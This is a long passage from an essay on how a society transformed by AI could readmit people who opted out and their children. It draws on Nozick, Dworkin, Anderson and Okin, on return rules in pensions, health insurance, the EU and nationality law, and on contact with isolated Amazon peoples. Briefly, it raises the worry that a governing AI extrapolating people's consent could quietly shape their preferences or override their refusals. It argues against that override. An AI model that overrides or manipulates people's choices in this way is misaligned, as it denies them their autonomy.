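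Nozick's examples show when Joan would have a claim. The owner of the only island in the area may not order a shipwrecked sailor off it. If every water hole in the desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though he didn't cause the drought. Nozick adds that the case would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep his from drying up. So if Joan's region becomes uninhabitable and the insiders own everywhere else, they have to let her in. These examples don't give her a claim while she can still live in her village.

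On this view, Joan's right to stand on the island does not entitle her to a cure for her illness at its hospital. Nozick imagines a researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick argues that the researcher deprives nobody, even those who die without the drug, because others could have used the same chemicals.

Nozick lets some claims grow with time. If someone finds a healing substance in a remote place, nobody is worse off at first, because nobody else would have found it. But the chance that someone else would have found it rises over the years, so he suggests limiting the finder's rights, for instance the right to bequeath the substance. He would limit patents to roughly the time independent discovery would have taken. If Joan's people would have needed 200 years to find the cure, she has no claim to it, but her distant descendants do.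 Similarly, outsiders without AI lose nothing today when someone settles a galaxy they can't reach, but they might have reached it eventually.

One argument for letting the first claimants keep what they took also supports letting Joan in. *Down with the Lockean Proviso* (Kinsella, 2009) quotes the philosopher David Schmidtz, who says that the first people to claim resources benefit latecomers far more than they benefit themselves, because ownership makes trade possible and trade creates wealth. A child born in a rich country today is much better off than the farmer who first fenced the land, but the child benefits by living in the economy that grew from it. Someone shut out of that economy gets little or no benefit, so insiders who use this argument against Joan's claim to a share have a strong reason to let her in.

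Nozick makes a related concession in a note on the socialist Charles Fourier, who thought civilisation owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because it had taken away their freedom to gather, hunt and pasture animals. Nozick would compensate only people for whom civilisation was a net loss, if there were any. He may have expected few, but outsiders who lose open land or a dark night sky, and refuse the medicine and machines that came with the change, could well qualify.

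Egalitarians read Locke's condition as a right to a fair share of the earth's resources. Wikipedia's *Lockean proviso* describes the Georgist version, in which people may hold land only while they pay its market rent to the community, because a positive rent shows that equally good land is no longer free for the taking. If outsiders still belong to that community, which insiders would dispute, their share of the rent could fund the reserve, and the money would be theirs by right rather than a gift.

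A fair share may still leave Joan at someone's mercy. *The Lockean Enough-and-as-Good Proviso* (2012) objects that Locke and his modern followers all leave some people subject to the arbitrary will of others. The article describes Locke's condition as setting the fair share of each "employable person", a phrase that fits badly in an economy with no use for Joan's labour. The condition can support a claim to admission and a share of resources, but not to participation, because no amount of land would secure that.

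### Whether she has only herself to blame

Insiders may say that Joan knew what she was giving up. The strongest version of this reply uses Ronald Dworkin's 1981 distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is the outcome of a deliberate gamble whose risk the person could have foreseen and declined. Brute luck is the outcome of risks that people didn't choose, or took without knowing what might follow. Dworkin thinks equality requires a society to compensate people for bad brute luck, but not for bad option luck if they had a chance to insure against it.

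Joan chose to leave, but neither she, at 30, nor the people who stayed could have known what thirty years of superintelligence would produce, so much of her loss looks like brute luck. It matters more whether she could have insured herself against changing her mind, through a right of return with a reserved share. Dworkin's followers could leave her with the loss if the society offered her this insurance at a low price and she refused, but not if nobody offered it.

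Elizabeth Anderson attacked this way of thinking in 1999. She imagined a driver who turns down insurance, carelessly causes a crash and needs a hospital. Dworkin's principle seems to allow the hospital to let him die. *Elizabeth Anderson: Democratic Equality* quotes her as saying that "some outcomes are so awful that no one deserves to suffer them", including imprudent people. She also argues that the hospital shouldn't justify saving him by saying he can't be trusted to make his own choices, because nobody could accept that reason and keep their self-respect. By the same reasoning, Amodei's suspicion that people refuse AI out of poor judgment would be a bad reason for admitting Joan, even if it got her in.

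*In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism* sets out a practical reply on behalf of Dworkin's approach. If society treats the uninsured whenever they turn up, it encourages people to skip insurance and let others pay. But Joan's free ride would be small. The careless driver saved the premium and still used the road, while Joan has gone without the transformed society's benefits for thirty years. She might owe something to the people who tried the first enhancements and found out which were dangerous, since she would get the safe version. That could justify charging her a fee, but not letting her die at the entrance.

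For Anderson, equality is about how people treat one another. According to *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, a set of Pomona College course notes, she thinks the distribution of resources matters only through its effects on social relationships. Joan could then own a thousand times the average and still not be an equal if nobody inside would listen to her. Anderson also thinks people are entitled to the abilities they need to function as equal citizens, which in a society of enhanced minds could mean a right to free enhancement.

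Anderson's argument concerns people who share a society, and insiders could say that Joan left theirs. If she did, the argument is much weaker in her case. She could more safely rely on Locke's, because his condition protects anyone who might have used what others took.

### Children who never chose

None of the arguments about imprudence applies to Joan's son. He took no gamble and refused no insurance, and being born outside is brute luck under any definition. Insiders might say that his mother chose for him, as parents choose a child's country and language. Her choice explains why he lived outside as a child, but it doesn't give anyone the right to keep him out at 25.

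A subtler reply draws on the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. If Joan had stayed, she would have met other people and her son would never have been born, so he can hardly complain that her choice made him worse off. But his complaint is about the official who turns him away now, and that official's decision does make him worse off.

It is harder to settle what he needs in order to ask. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), an article on realistic rights of exit, Susan Moller Okin argued that the right to leave the group one grew up in must override any right of the group. Ben-Porath quotes her calling the absence of this right a serious violation of a freedom basic to liberalism. Okin argued that many girls in strict communities have the right only on paper, because their upbringing has never given them the means to use it. A contributor to the Boston Review debate on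 her work agreed that freedom to leave is crucial but not sufficient, given what some girls have learned about their place. Kukathas disagrees, arguing that a community need only let people leave, whether or not it has prepared them.

If Okin is right, a formal right to apply at 25 would not be enough for Joan's son. Somebody would also have to teach him as a child what lies outside and how to judge it, and his mother may have left to prevent exactly that. Ben-Porath takes the parents' side here. She thinks compulsory lessons in autonomy intrude too far into a community's life, and that the state should help adults who have decided to leave. Franky, one of the lost boys she describes, stopped believing the sect leader's teachings as a teenager and walked out, although nobody had raised him to think for himself. But she thinks the state should step in, whatever the culture, when a community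 violates someone's basic rights, as with a 17-year-old mother whose child's father was apparently a relative twice her age.

Ben-Porath's position assumes that an adult can make up for what he missed as a child. That is reasonable for a teenager who needs a diploma, but it may be false for someone entering a society of enhanced minds, if the best enhancements work only on embryos or young brains. He would then be too old for them by the time he was old enough to choose, and the case for reaching him earlier would be much stronger than the one Okin needed. If enhancements work at any age, his parents can raise him as they like and he loses little. Part of the dispute therefore depends on whether the best enhancements will work on adults, which nobody yet knows.

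Insiders would have to be careful with any power to intervene on children's behalf. Phillips (2007), in *Multiculturalism without Culture*, accepts much of Okin's argument but observes that people with no record of supporting women's rights took up claims about mistreated women to justify their dislike of minorities. People who found the outsiders backward could use claims about children in the same way. A modest rule would leave the schools alone but require that every child learn to read and, by 16, learn that another society exists and where to ask about it. A complete firewall would rule out even this, which is a serious objection to having one.

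### A request, a regular question or a prediction

Even if the insiders accept that they owe Joan and her son a way in, someone still has to start the process, and the published designs differ on who that should be.

Waiting for people to ask to come leaves them alone until they do, and a request is good evidence of what someone wants. But the people who most need to leave may be the least able to ask. Joan's son may not know that he can ask, and a wife whose husband opens her letters may not dare to. In a small village, someone seen on the road to the office could lose her friends before she had decided anything.

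Asking everyone at fixed intervals avoids that. If a visitor speaks privately with each adult every ten years, nobody reveals anything by attending, and everyone hears that the option exists. Only a rule that treats silence as a choice to stay outside respects the original decision to opt out, because under the opposite rule insiders could collect everyone who was ill, frightened or out in the fields that day. Even then, the visits put pressure on people and keep those who want to forget the transformed society from doing so. Ten years is also a long time for someone with a tumour to wait, so the visits work best alongside a right to ask to rejoin between them.

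Under extrapolated consent, the governing AI predicts what a person would agree to instead of asking them. The case for this is strongest when the person can't answer. Doctors already treat unconscious strangers on the assumption that they would agree. Outsiders behind a firewall are somewhat like those patients, since nobody can ask them about a cure they have never heard of.

Nobody can check the prediction. *Mapping Positive Visions* makes this objection to every plan of this kind, arguing that people have no straightforward way to confirm that an AI's account of their considered wishes is right, and that an AI that represents someone's preferences may also be quietly shaping them. The result also depends on whose wishes the AI starts from. If it extrapolates from a newborn, who has no attachment to village life, it will probably conclude that the child should grow up inside. Given the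 same person at 50, it may well conclude that she should stay where she is and that nobody should have taken her as a baby. Both predictions could be accurate, and an official who wanted a particular answer could choose the age that gave it.

If Joan is awake and the AI predicts that she would want the cure, it can send someone to ask her. The prediction justifies asking her, but not moving her without her agreement. Asking breaches the firewall for one person and may disturb her last weeks if the prediction was wrong, but those are much smaller wrongs than moving her would be.

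She might hear the offer and still refuse. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent sure that she would be glad afterwards if it saved her anyway. One argument for saving her is that death is the one mistake she can't correct, whereas she could refuse further treatment once cured. But her later gladness is weak evidence that saving her was right if the treatment or the new life helped to produce it. Saving her would also be hard to undo if she thinks that a life should end, because she would have to choose death a second time, in good health and among strangers. Overruling her would also mean that no outsider's refusal counted once the AI was confident enough, which would end the right to opt out for everybody.

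The case is hardest if Joan is unconscious. She could have left instructions when she opted out, and the insiders should have asked her for them, but at 30 she may not have known what to write, and her son never had the chance to leave any. Without instructions, the insiders have to guess, but they can choose the guess that is easiest to undo. They can cure the illness without enhancing her, tell her son where she is, and wait until she wakes to ask her what she wants. They should take her home if she wants to go.

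## Laws and schemes that govern return after an opt-out

Governments, insurers and the European Union already have rules for people or countries that left and want to return, and these rules are seldom accommodating. Some permanently exclude anyone who applies even a day late. The rules provide much more evidence about admission and equal standing than about participation, because a retired minister who rejoins a pension system, for example, doesn't need cognitive enhancement to use it. But people have lived under these rules, and legislators have had to change some of them when those who had left wanted to return.

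### Why a scheme would discourage waiting

Suppose it costs 10 to join a scheme at the start, because the first members have to build it, and every member gains 30 once it works. An early joiner nets 20, while someone who waits until it is built and joins for free nets 30. Everyone would rather wait, but if everyone does, nobody builds the scheme. Charging latecomers a fee of 10 removes the advantage of waiting, because both then net 20. A higher fee punishes latecomers for waiting, because it leaves them worse off than early joiners.

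The fee that removes the latecomer's advantage depends on whether the early years were pleasant or risky. If early members also enjoyed benefits worth 4 while the latecomer was away, they net 24, and a fee of 6 is enough. Suppose instead that there were no such benefits and the scheme has an even chance of failing and giving nobody anything. An early joiner pays 10 either way, so she nets 5 on average. Someone who waits will join only if the scheme works, so she nets 15 minus half the fee on average. The two are equal at a fee of 20, twice what the early members paid. Both adjustments would apply to Joan, with the first lowering the fee and the second raising it.

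Insurers have another reason to restrict return, called adverse selection. The people keenest to join an insurance scheme tend to be those who will cost it most. Suppose 10 people out of every 100 fall ill each year, and treating each one costs 1,000. If all 100 belong, the premium is 100. If people may join after falling ill, some healthy members will leave and wait until they need treatment. Once 45 have left, the remaining 55 must pay about 182 each, so more healthy people leave. In the end, only the 10 ill people belong, and each pays 1,000, the full cost of their own treatment.

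Joan, who is ill at 60 and has paid nothing for thirty years, is exactly the kind of applicant an insurer worries about.

### Ministers who opted out of Social Security

American ministers may opt out of Social Security, the federal system of pensions and disability insurance, on their earnings from ministry. They must object to public insurance on religious or conscientious grounds, and the IRS's *Topic no. 417, Earnings for clergy* rules out economic reasons. They have to apply by the tax deadline for their second year with at least $400 of self-employment earnings, part of it from ministry, so most decide near the start of their careers. About 2,000 a year receive the exemption, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Path Back to Social Security for Faith Leaders Signed into Law* (2026).

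The tax code makes a minister's exemption from Social Security taxes irrevocable, but Congress has occasionally let ministers revoke it. The Social Security Administration's *Ministers, Members of Religious Orders, and Christian Science Practitioners* lists temporary windows created by laws of 1977, 1986 and 1999. President Trump signed a fourth law, the Clergy Act, on 20 October 2026. These laws came 9, 13 and 27 years apart. A minister who opted out at 25 in 2003, just after the third window closed, will be 51 when the new one opens.

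Under the bill that the House passed (Congressional Record, 2026), ministers can rejoin from the tax year 2029 or 2030 if they apply by the deadline for their 2030 tax return, normally April 2031. Anyone who applies after the deadline for the first year they want covered must pay that year's tax in full with the application. Ministers who rejoin can never opt out again. The offer applies only to exemptions in force in 2026, so a minister who first opts out in 2027 will have no way back unless Congress acts a fifth time.

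The Act charges no fee to rejoin, but ministers cannot later earn credit for income they received under the exemption, according to the Social Security Administration's *Exemptions from Self-Employment Coverage*. Pathway's *Clergy Act signed into law* (2026) reports, from information supplied by Senator Katie Britt, that those who return will typically need about ten years of covered work to qualify for benefits. A minister who rejoins at 60 and has never held another job would qualify at about 70. Credits from other jobs count toward the requirement, because the exemption covers only ministerial income.

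Britt, who supported the bill, said that many ministers had opted out at the very start of their careers without fully understanding the consequences, much as a friend of Joan's might say of her. Representative Vince Fong, who introduced the bill, told the House that many faced financial hardship as they neared retirement. The exemption was only ever open to people with a religious or conscientious objection, but nobody in the House debate asked whether the ministers' consciences had changed. Church Law & Tax's *Church & Clergy Tax Guide* says that ministers often want to rejoin to qualify for Medicare, the public health insurance for people over 65. The theory of adverse selection predicts that people will return when they need the benefits, but everyone grows old, and nothing indicates that the ministers who want to return are sicker than the rest.

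The committee approved the bill by 40 votes to 0, and the House by 350 to 5. Not every group of returners may get the same support. Ministers are few and popular, and they will pay full tax from the day they rejoin. They also never left the country and could vote throughout, and their bill had the support of the National Association of Evangelicals and AARP, the large lobby for older Americans. Outsiders who had given up their vote in the transformed society would have to rely on people inside to advocate for them.

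Getting information was also a problem. The Social Security Administration's *Handling Inquiries About Ministerial Provisions* (2024) said staff could tell anyone who asked about revoking the exemption that it was irrevocable, and refer those who wanted details to the IRS. This was correct in 2024, since no window was open, but a minister who had heard it might not have asked again. The Clergy Act, as the House passed it, requires the head of the IRS to give Congress, within 90 days, a plan for informing ministers. Someone returning from a firewalled region would need such notice even more.

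### The German age limit

Most German employees must belong to the statutory health insurance system, but those who earn more than a set limit may choose private insurance. betanet, a German guide to social law, gives the limit as €73,800 a year, the 2025 figure. Statutory contributions depend mainly on income. Private premiums depend on a person's age and health when the policy begins, so a healthy, well-paid 30-year-old can often save money by going private. The saving tends to shrink or disappear in old age. Without a restriction on returning, people could pay the low private premium when young and move to the statutory system when they became expensive to treat.

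German law therefore closes most routes back to statutory health insurance at 55. An older person who takes a job that would normally bring compulsory statutory cover stays outside the system if she had no such cover in the previous five years and was exempt, self-employed or otherwise not required to insure for at least half of that time. A research note for the German parliament, *Wechsel von der Privaten in die Gesetzliche Krankenversicherung* (2020), explains that a single day of statutory cover during those five years is enough to avoid this exclusion.

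Suppose two women have been privately insured since they were 30. One takes an ordinary insured job for a month at 53, then goes back to being self-employed. At 57, both are offered the same modestly paid post. The first joins the statutory system and the second can't, although the first has paid only one more month of contributions. The rule makes waiting risky, but it is a very poor measure of how much someone has contributed.

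People who can't return to the statutory system still have health insurance. Private insurers must offer a basic tariff with comparable benefits, priced no higher than the maximum statutory contribution. Joan would be worse off than they are if her region had only the medicine of the year she left. A society that copied Germany's age limit without the basic tariff would treat people who opt out more harshly than Germany does.

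### Paying for the years away

American Medicare lets people return late, but charges them for it. Part B covers doctors' visits and outpatient care. Most people can join without a penalty around their 65th birthday, or later if they have insurance through their own or their spouse's current job. Otherwise, they pay an extra 10 per cent of the standard premium for every full year they delayed, for as long as they have Part B. The standard premium in 2026 is $202.90 a month, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of services for older people, so someone who joins ten years late pays twice that, $405.80.

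A person who joins ten years late avoids ten years of premiums, and this penalty then doubles her premium. If premiums stay the same, she repays what she avoided after ten years. That period is the same however long she delays, because each avoided year adds a tenth of a premium to every later year. Waiting saves her money if she dies five years after joining, but if she lives another twenty, she pays back twice what she saved. Actual premiums have risen, and because the penalty is a percentage of each year's new premium, she would repay her savings sooner.

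The penalty looks milder when compared with the cost of care. KFF's *Medicare Beneficiaries Are Not Insulated from Affordability Challenges* notes that premiums are set to cover only 25 per cent of Part B spending, so the full cost is about $812 a month per person. Someone would have to join thirty years late, at 95, to pay that much. Anyone who joins late but before then still pays less than the average cost of care, and taxpayers cover most of the rest.

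Medicare's hospital insurance, Part A, has a temporary penalty for late enrolment. CMS's *2026 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2025) reports that about 99 per cent of beneficiaries pay no premium for Part A because they have at least 40 quarters, or ten years, of covered work. People without enough work history, who may include ministers who opted out, pay up to $565 a month and may owe a penalty if they buy it late, according to the official fact sheet *2026 Medicare costs*. The penalty is 10 per cent of the premium for twice as many years as they delayed. Someone who waits five years pays the penalty for ten, a total of one year's premium. That is a fifth of the premiums she avoided, so she keeps most of the savings from waiting.

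Australia's Lifetime Health Cover uses a different method to recover the same fraction, about a fifth, of what late joiners avoided paying. Australians have public health care, but the government wants them to buy private hospital cover while they are young. People who first buy it later pay a loading on their premiums of 2 per cent for each year they are over 30, up to 70 per cent. The loading ends after ten years of continuous cover. Someone who joins at 60 has avoided about thirty years of premiums and pays 60 per cent extra for ten years, which equals six years' premiums.

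Someone who considers only money would therefore do well to wait, unless they expected to need a private hospital. Insurers can also make new members wait up to 12 months before covering an illness they already have. This deals with adverse selection more directly than the loading, since it stops people from buying cover just before they need treatment.

The Australian rules contain an exception that would suit Joan's son. New migrants over 30 pay no loading if they buy hospital cover within a year of registering for full public health benefits. They couldn't have joined earlier, so there is no delay to discourage. An official who applied the same reasoning would charge Joan for her thirty years away and her son nothing, provided he joined soon after learning that he could.

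### Re-enrolment by default

Britain's Pensions Act 2008 requires employers to re-enrol workers who have left a workplace pension, without waiting for them to ask. An employer must first enrol most workers between 22 and state pension age who earn more than £10,000 a year. A worker who opts out within a month gets her contributions back. About every three years, the employer must re-enrol the eligible workers who left, though it may skip anyone who opted out in the previous 12 months. Workers can opt out again each time, and they can ask to rejoin in between without giving a reason.

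There is no fee, but someone who stays out loses her employer's contributions and any growth on them. The minimum contribution is 3 per cent of a band of earnings, or about £700 a year for a worker on £30,000.

Return can be this easy partly because most of these pensions are individual pots. A returner saves into her own pot and takes nothing from those who stayed in, so neither free riding nor adverse selection is a serious concern. The three-yearly cycle also helps people who opted out when money was short and then forgot about it, whereas a right to apply would not.

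Under the rule, people who say nothing are counted as agreeing to join. That is tolerable for a pension, because a worker who objects can fill in a form and get her money back. It would be a poor model for entry that included mental enhancement, because a refund could not undo the changes to her mind.

### Back to the start of the queue

A country that leaves the European Union has no special right to return. Under Article 50(5) of the Treaty on European Union, a former member must apply through the same procedure as any other applicant. Article 49 requires it to be a European state that respects the Union's values and is committed to promoting them. The governments of all the member states must agree to admit it, the European Parliament must consent, and every member state must ratify the accession treaty.

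The United Kingdom left the European Union in January 2020, after 47 years. As a member, it had the right to keep the pound, stayed outside the passport-free Schengen area and received a rebate on its payments to the EU budget. It could ask for the same terms again, but any member state could refuse. In a YouGov survey of July 2025, 54 per cent of Britons supported rejoining, but only 36 per cent did if it meant giving up the old exemptions.

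Britain's Labour government was elected on a promise not to rejoin the EU, its single market or its customs union, but by the start of 2026 it was returning to some shared activities one at a time. In December 2025, for example, it agreed to rejoin Erasmus+, the student exchange programme, from 2027. Joan might want a similar partial return, with access to her sister's university but without rejoining the government.

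The EU case differs from the others because the whole group left together and has to return together. Britons who wanted to stay lost their EU citizenship with everyone else, and they can't individually apply to Brussels to get it back. If Joan's region had opted out by vote, and the transformed society accepted only whole regions, she would first have to persuade her neighbours. The drift described earlier occurs here too, on a small scale. British law closely matched EU law on the day the country left, and each new rule that only one side adopts gives the two more to reconcile if Britain rejoins.

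### Coming home as of right

Some laws give people a right to return whatever their reasons for coming back, though their reasons for leaving may matter. Under section 13 of the British Nationality Act 1981, a person who gave up British citizenship to keep or acquire another nationality is entitled to regain it once. She must apply, be of good character and pay a fee of more than £1,000, but there is no deadline.

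Someone who renounced for any other reason, or who has already used the right, depends on the Home Secretary's discretion. The law therefore favours people who renounced because another country forbade dual nationality over people who renounced in protest. It would treat Joan less favourably if she opted out from conviction than if her village had made her renounce her old citizenship before she could settle there.

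The right also belongs only to the person who renounced. A child born abroad in the meantime does not become British when his mother resumes her citizenship, and he can't use section 13 because he never renounced his own. A law that lets people reverse an opt-out may similarly not cover their children, who never had the choice.

Article 12(4) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty with more than 170 parties, provides that no one shall be "arbitrarily deprived of the right to enter his own country". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said in 1999 that there are few, if any, circumstances in which keeping a person out of their own country could be reasonable. It also said that the right may entitle someone born abroad to enter for the first time, for instance if they are a national of the country, and that "his own country" can include a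 country where the person is not a national but has special ties.

Joan could make a reasonable case that the society she grew up in is still her own country, especially if it occupies the same territory. The people inside might answer that the country she left no longer exists. Her son's claim would depend on whether he had inherited her nationality or had other ties. If either claim succeeded, the treaty would give that person a right to enter and stay, but no property. The committee cannot force a government to open its border.

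### Alaska's dividend

Alaska nearly ranked its residents permanently by when they arrived. In 1980 the state decided to pay residents a yearly dividend from a fund in which it invests part of its oil income. Each adult would get one unit for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. At the first planned value of $50 a unit, a one-year resident would receive $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would receive $1,050.

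Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Alaska had argued that the plan encouraged people to stay, encouraged careful management of the fund and rewarded past contributions. The Court found that the first two aims didn't justify paying people for years before the plan existed, and that the third wasn't a legitimate aim. It reasoned that if a state could pay people according to their years of residence, it might also allocate access to schools or public jobs that way, and divide its citizens into a growing number of permanent classes.

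The plan would have kept Joan behind her sister for the rest of her life. If it had existed in the transformed society and Joan had come back with 1 unit when her sister had 31, they would have had 31 and 61 after another thirty years. The ratio would have improved, but her sister would still have received thirty more units every year.

Alaska instead paid every eligible resident $1,000 in 1982, and again in 2025. Newcomers must live there for a full calendar year before they qualify. They then receive an equal share of future dividends but not the ones they missed, whereas a trust would have kept a share in reserve. The ruling binds only American governments, and it concerned people who had already become residents, so it doesn't apply to someone still waiting to be admitted. But it is a rare case in which a court considered and rejected the claim that early members deserve a permanently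 larger share of a common resource.

### The rules compared

| Scheme | Price of return | Deadline | Disadvantage that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ministers and Social Security | Ordinary tax from the year of return | Normally April 2031 | No credit for exempt years; about ten years' covered work to qualify |
| German statutory health insurance | Ordinary contributions, if a route is open | Usually age 55 | Usually lifelong exclusion |
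| Medicare Part B | 10 per cent of the premium for each full year of delay | None, but enrolment for latecomers is seasonal | The surcharge lasts as long as the cover |
| Australian hospital cover | 2 per cent for each year over 30, up to 70 per cent | None | The loading ends after ten years |
| UK workplace pensions | None | None; re-enrolment about every three years | Missed contributions and growth |
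| EU membership | Whatever the accession treaty requires | None | Old exemptions may be gone |
| British nationality | A fee | None, but the right works only once | None for the returner; her children don't share the right |
| Article 12(4) | None | None | Entry brings no claim on resources |
| Alaska's dividend | None | None; a full calendar year of residence before the first payment | Missed dividends |

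### What great abundance would change

Adverse selection would mostly stop mattering if treatment became very cheap. The German age limit and the Australian waiting periods protect a pool of money from people who join when they need expensive care. In the earlier example, treating each illness cost 1,000. If an automated hospital could do it for 1, a scheme that only ill people joined would charge each of them 1, and the healthy would have no reason to object. If a society could cure Joan for almost nothing, the cost to the pool would no longer justify excluding her.

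The case for charging free riders would weaken too, but more slowly. A fee encourages people to join early, and once AI can build whatever the society needs, it hardly matters how many do. Wealth would not compensate as easily for the risks early members took with their own minds. If new enhancements still need volunteers, the society may want to reward the people who go first, but it could do that directly, without charging those who come later.

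Deadlines exist partly to help insurers and governments plan, because they have to know how many people they may have to pay. If hospital care were nearly free, that number would hardly matter. But it would still matter for anything we can't make more of, such as stars. People who didn't opt out might reasonably want to know by some date how much to reserve for those who may return, although that date could be very distant if a long delay does them little harm.

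The EU's requirement of unanimous consent has much less to do with scarcity. New members vote on laws that bind the old ones, and producing more goods can't give everyone more influence. If 1 per cent of the population opted out and later returned, they would have 1 per cent of the votes, but if half had left, they could return with half the votes and change rules they had never lived under. A society could let returners in at once and give them the vote after a few years, as many countries do with immigrants. As *Zobel* illustrates, the delay would have to end at some point to avoid creating a permanent lower class.

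Checks on dangerous people would also remain, and might become stricter. British law already requires former citizens to be of good character to regain citizenship. If anyone inside a society could cheaply obtain a machine able to make a new disease, that society would have more reason to screen people coming in, however rich it was.

Long lives would make some present rules much harsher than lawmakers intended. Someone who joins Medicare Part B ten years late will, by 85, have paid as much in penalties as they saved in premiums, and most people don't live long after that. If Joan were cured and lived for another 1,000 years, she would spend the first ten repaying the premiums she had avoided and then go on paying the penalty for the other 990. A society that adopted today's surcharges would have to give each an end date, as Australia has done.

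## Groups that lived apart and joined late

Laws on return reveal little about entering a society that has become strange. Better evidence comes from three groups whose members grew up outside a larger society and then entered it: the isolated peoples of the Amazon, people who leave the Amish, and North Koreans who settle in South Korea. Most of them, like Joan's son, never chose to live apart.

### When arrival itself kills

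Contact with outsiders has often brought new diseases to the peoples of the Amazon. For *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) searched ethnographic records and found 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008, which together killed more than 11,000 people. For each epidemic, they recorded the prior population, the number of deaths, the disease if known, and the years since the society's first sustained peaceful contact with outsiders. In the median epidemic, 32 people out of 180 died within a year. The average death rate was 25 per cent and the highest was 97 per cent.

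Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics. In a city of more than 250,000 people, somebody always has measles, so most residents catch it as children. In a village of 180, an outbreak infects almost everyone and then dies out because nobody is left to infect. By the time the disease returns, the people who became immune may have died of old age. Adults and children then fall ill together, and too few healthy people remain to find food or nurse the sick. People were vulnerable largely because of where they had lived. Genes may add to the danger, but researchers have struggled to show how, and death rates have fallen too fast for genes to be the main explanation.

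The death rate also falls as the years since contact pass. The curve that fits the records best is

0.26 × e^(−0.036*x*)

where *x* is the number of years since contact. It starts at 26 per cent, drops to 18 per cent after ten years and 4 per cent after fifty, and halves about every 19 years. It accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between epidemics, so it is a poor guide to what will happen in any one village.

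Contacts have also become less deadly over the decades. Walker and colleagues estimate a death rate of 24 per cent for a contact in 1963 and predict 10 per cent for one in 2015. There is little recent evidence behind the prediction, as their sample has only four epidemics since 2000. All four killed fewer than 5 per cent of the population, but two were outbreaks of hepatitis, which rarely kills many people. The rates are also per recorded epidemic, so they exclude contacts that made nobody ill. Some disastrous contacts by missionaries are missing too, because nobody documented them well enough.

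A few cases, several of which Hill saw himself, are more relevant to how to receive someone like Joan. When outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and injected antibiotics whenever a chest infection turned into pneumonia, and one person died. A missionary family joined 35 other Ache in 1979 and stayed permanently, and none of the 35 died from the contact. In Peru, missionaries looked after the Yora very well for up to six months, but then went on leave, and dozens of people died within weeks. Much the same happened at another Ache community in 1975, after a year of good care.

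Walker and colleagues conclude that a contact team can bring deaths close to zero if it provides medical care around the clock and stays for years or decades. The cases are few, and they favour planned contact themselves. Still, the deaths among the Yora are a clear warning against ending even a good entry programme on a fixed date.

Survivors' numbers usually recover, growing by almost 4 per cent a year within a decade of contact, a rate that would double a population in about 18 years. *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* puts the minimum population for reasonable long-term prospects at around 30 to 50 people. Recovery helps the group but not the individuals who died, who were disproportionately infants and the old. At 60, Joan would have been in one of the groups most at risk.

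### Guarding people who want to be left alone

For decades, the Brazilian government sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples, and many of those peoples were destroyed. *A Dangerous Controversy*, by the campaign group Survival International, recounts that the government's indigenous affairs department, FUNAI, adopted a policy of protecting their land instead in the late 1980s. Officials now normally let a group decide whether to seek contact, and initiate it themselves only in an emergency.

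Walker and Hill (2015), in *Protecting isolated tribes*, an editorial in *Science*, called for governments to plan contact with isolated groups instead of waiting for it. They thought these groups were "not viable in the long term". According to The Independent's *Forced contact with Amazon people would be 'genocide', tribe warns*, they called it an "illusion" that leaving such people alone protects them. Loggers, miners and drug traffickers reach them anyway and provide no medical care.

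When US academics proposed planned contact with isolated tribes, Survival International replied that the contacts they offered as good examples had left many people dead. A letter to *Science*, *Isolated tribes* (2015), argued that oil companies, loggers and governments that wanted the land would take over any such programme. FUNAI also rejected the proposal in an open letter that 18 experts signed, Griffin reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Survival International's *Brazilian experts blast US academics' call for uncontacted tribes to be forcibly contacted* quotes the experts' warning that "there is never absolute control in contact situations", even for a team with everything it needs.

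Nobody in this debate defends accidental contact. The Ache cases support Walker and Hill's claim that good care works, but the deaths after the missionaries' holidays support FUNAI's doubt that anyone can count on such care for decades. A government that can't keep loggers out of a forest may not be able to keep a clinic open there either.

The two sides also disagree about what isolated people want. Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?* describes Walker and Hill as arguing that these groups would eagerly accept contact if they had full information and knew that nobody was likely to enslave or massacre them. This is extrapolated consent, but in this case nobody can safely check the prediction, because asking an isolated people means going near them, which could kill them.

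Isolated peoples have shown some of their wishes without being interviewed. From the late 1990s, FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, guarded a patch of forest in Rondônia for one man, the last survivor of his people, who resisted every approach. He died there in 2022, and nobody outside ever learned his name. He could live alone because officials kept ranchers off his land for a quarter of a century.

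Such protection is often weak. In October 2025, Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted groups, 124 of them in Brazil. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups and mining about 40 per cent, according to CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*. Survival warned that almost half could disappear within a decade. In Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025), Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of an international working group on isolated peoples, said he didn't have enough information to endorse that forecast, though he agreed that the situation had reached a tipping point.

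Joan's village would need a guardian for the same reason if anyone inside wanted its land or energy. Measles is less likely to harm her, since a society able to enhance minds could presumably vaccinate her. But she might lack other defences that insiders had built up gradually. For instance, if they had spent thirty years learning to resist very persuasive machines, she could lose her savings or her judgment in her first week. This is a guess, but the risk would justify letting newcomers in slowly, with someone beside them.

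The comparison also fails because many isolated peoples, unlike Joan, did not decline a generous offer. They are descended from survivors of earlier massacres and slave raids, and they have good reason to expect violence from strangers.

### Leaving the Amish

The Amish are the nearest living example of a community that produces descendant entrants. They are a Christian group of about 400,000 people, mostly in the United States, who limit their use of cars, mains electricity and other technology. They trade with their neighbours and most learn English, so an Amish teenager knows that another society exists. She is already a citizen of that society, so no official has to admit her, and she can vote at 18.

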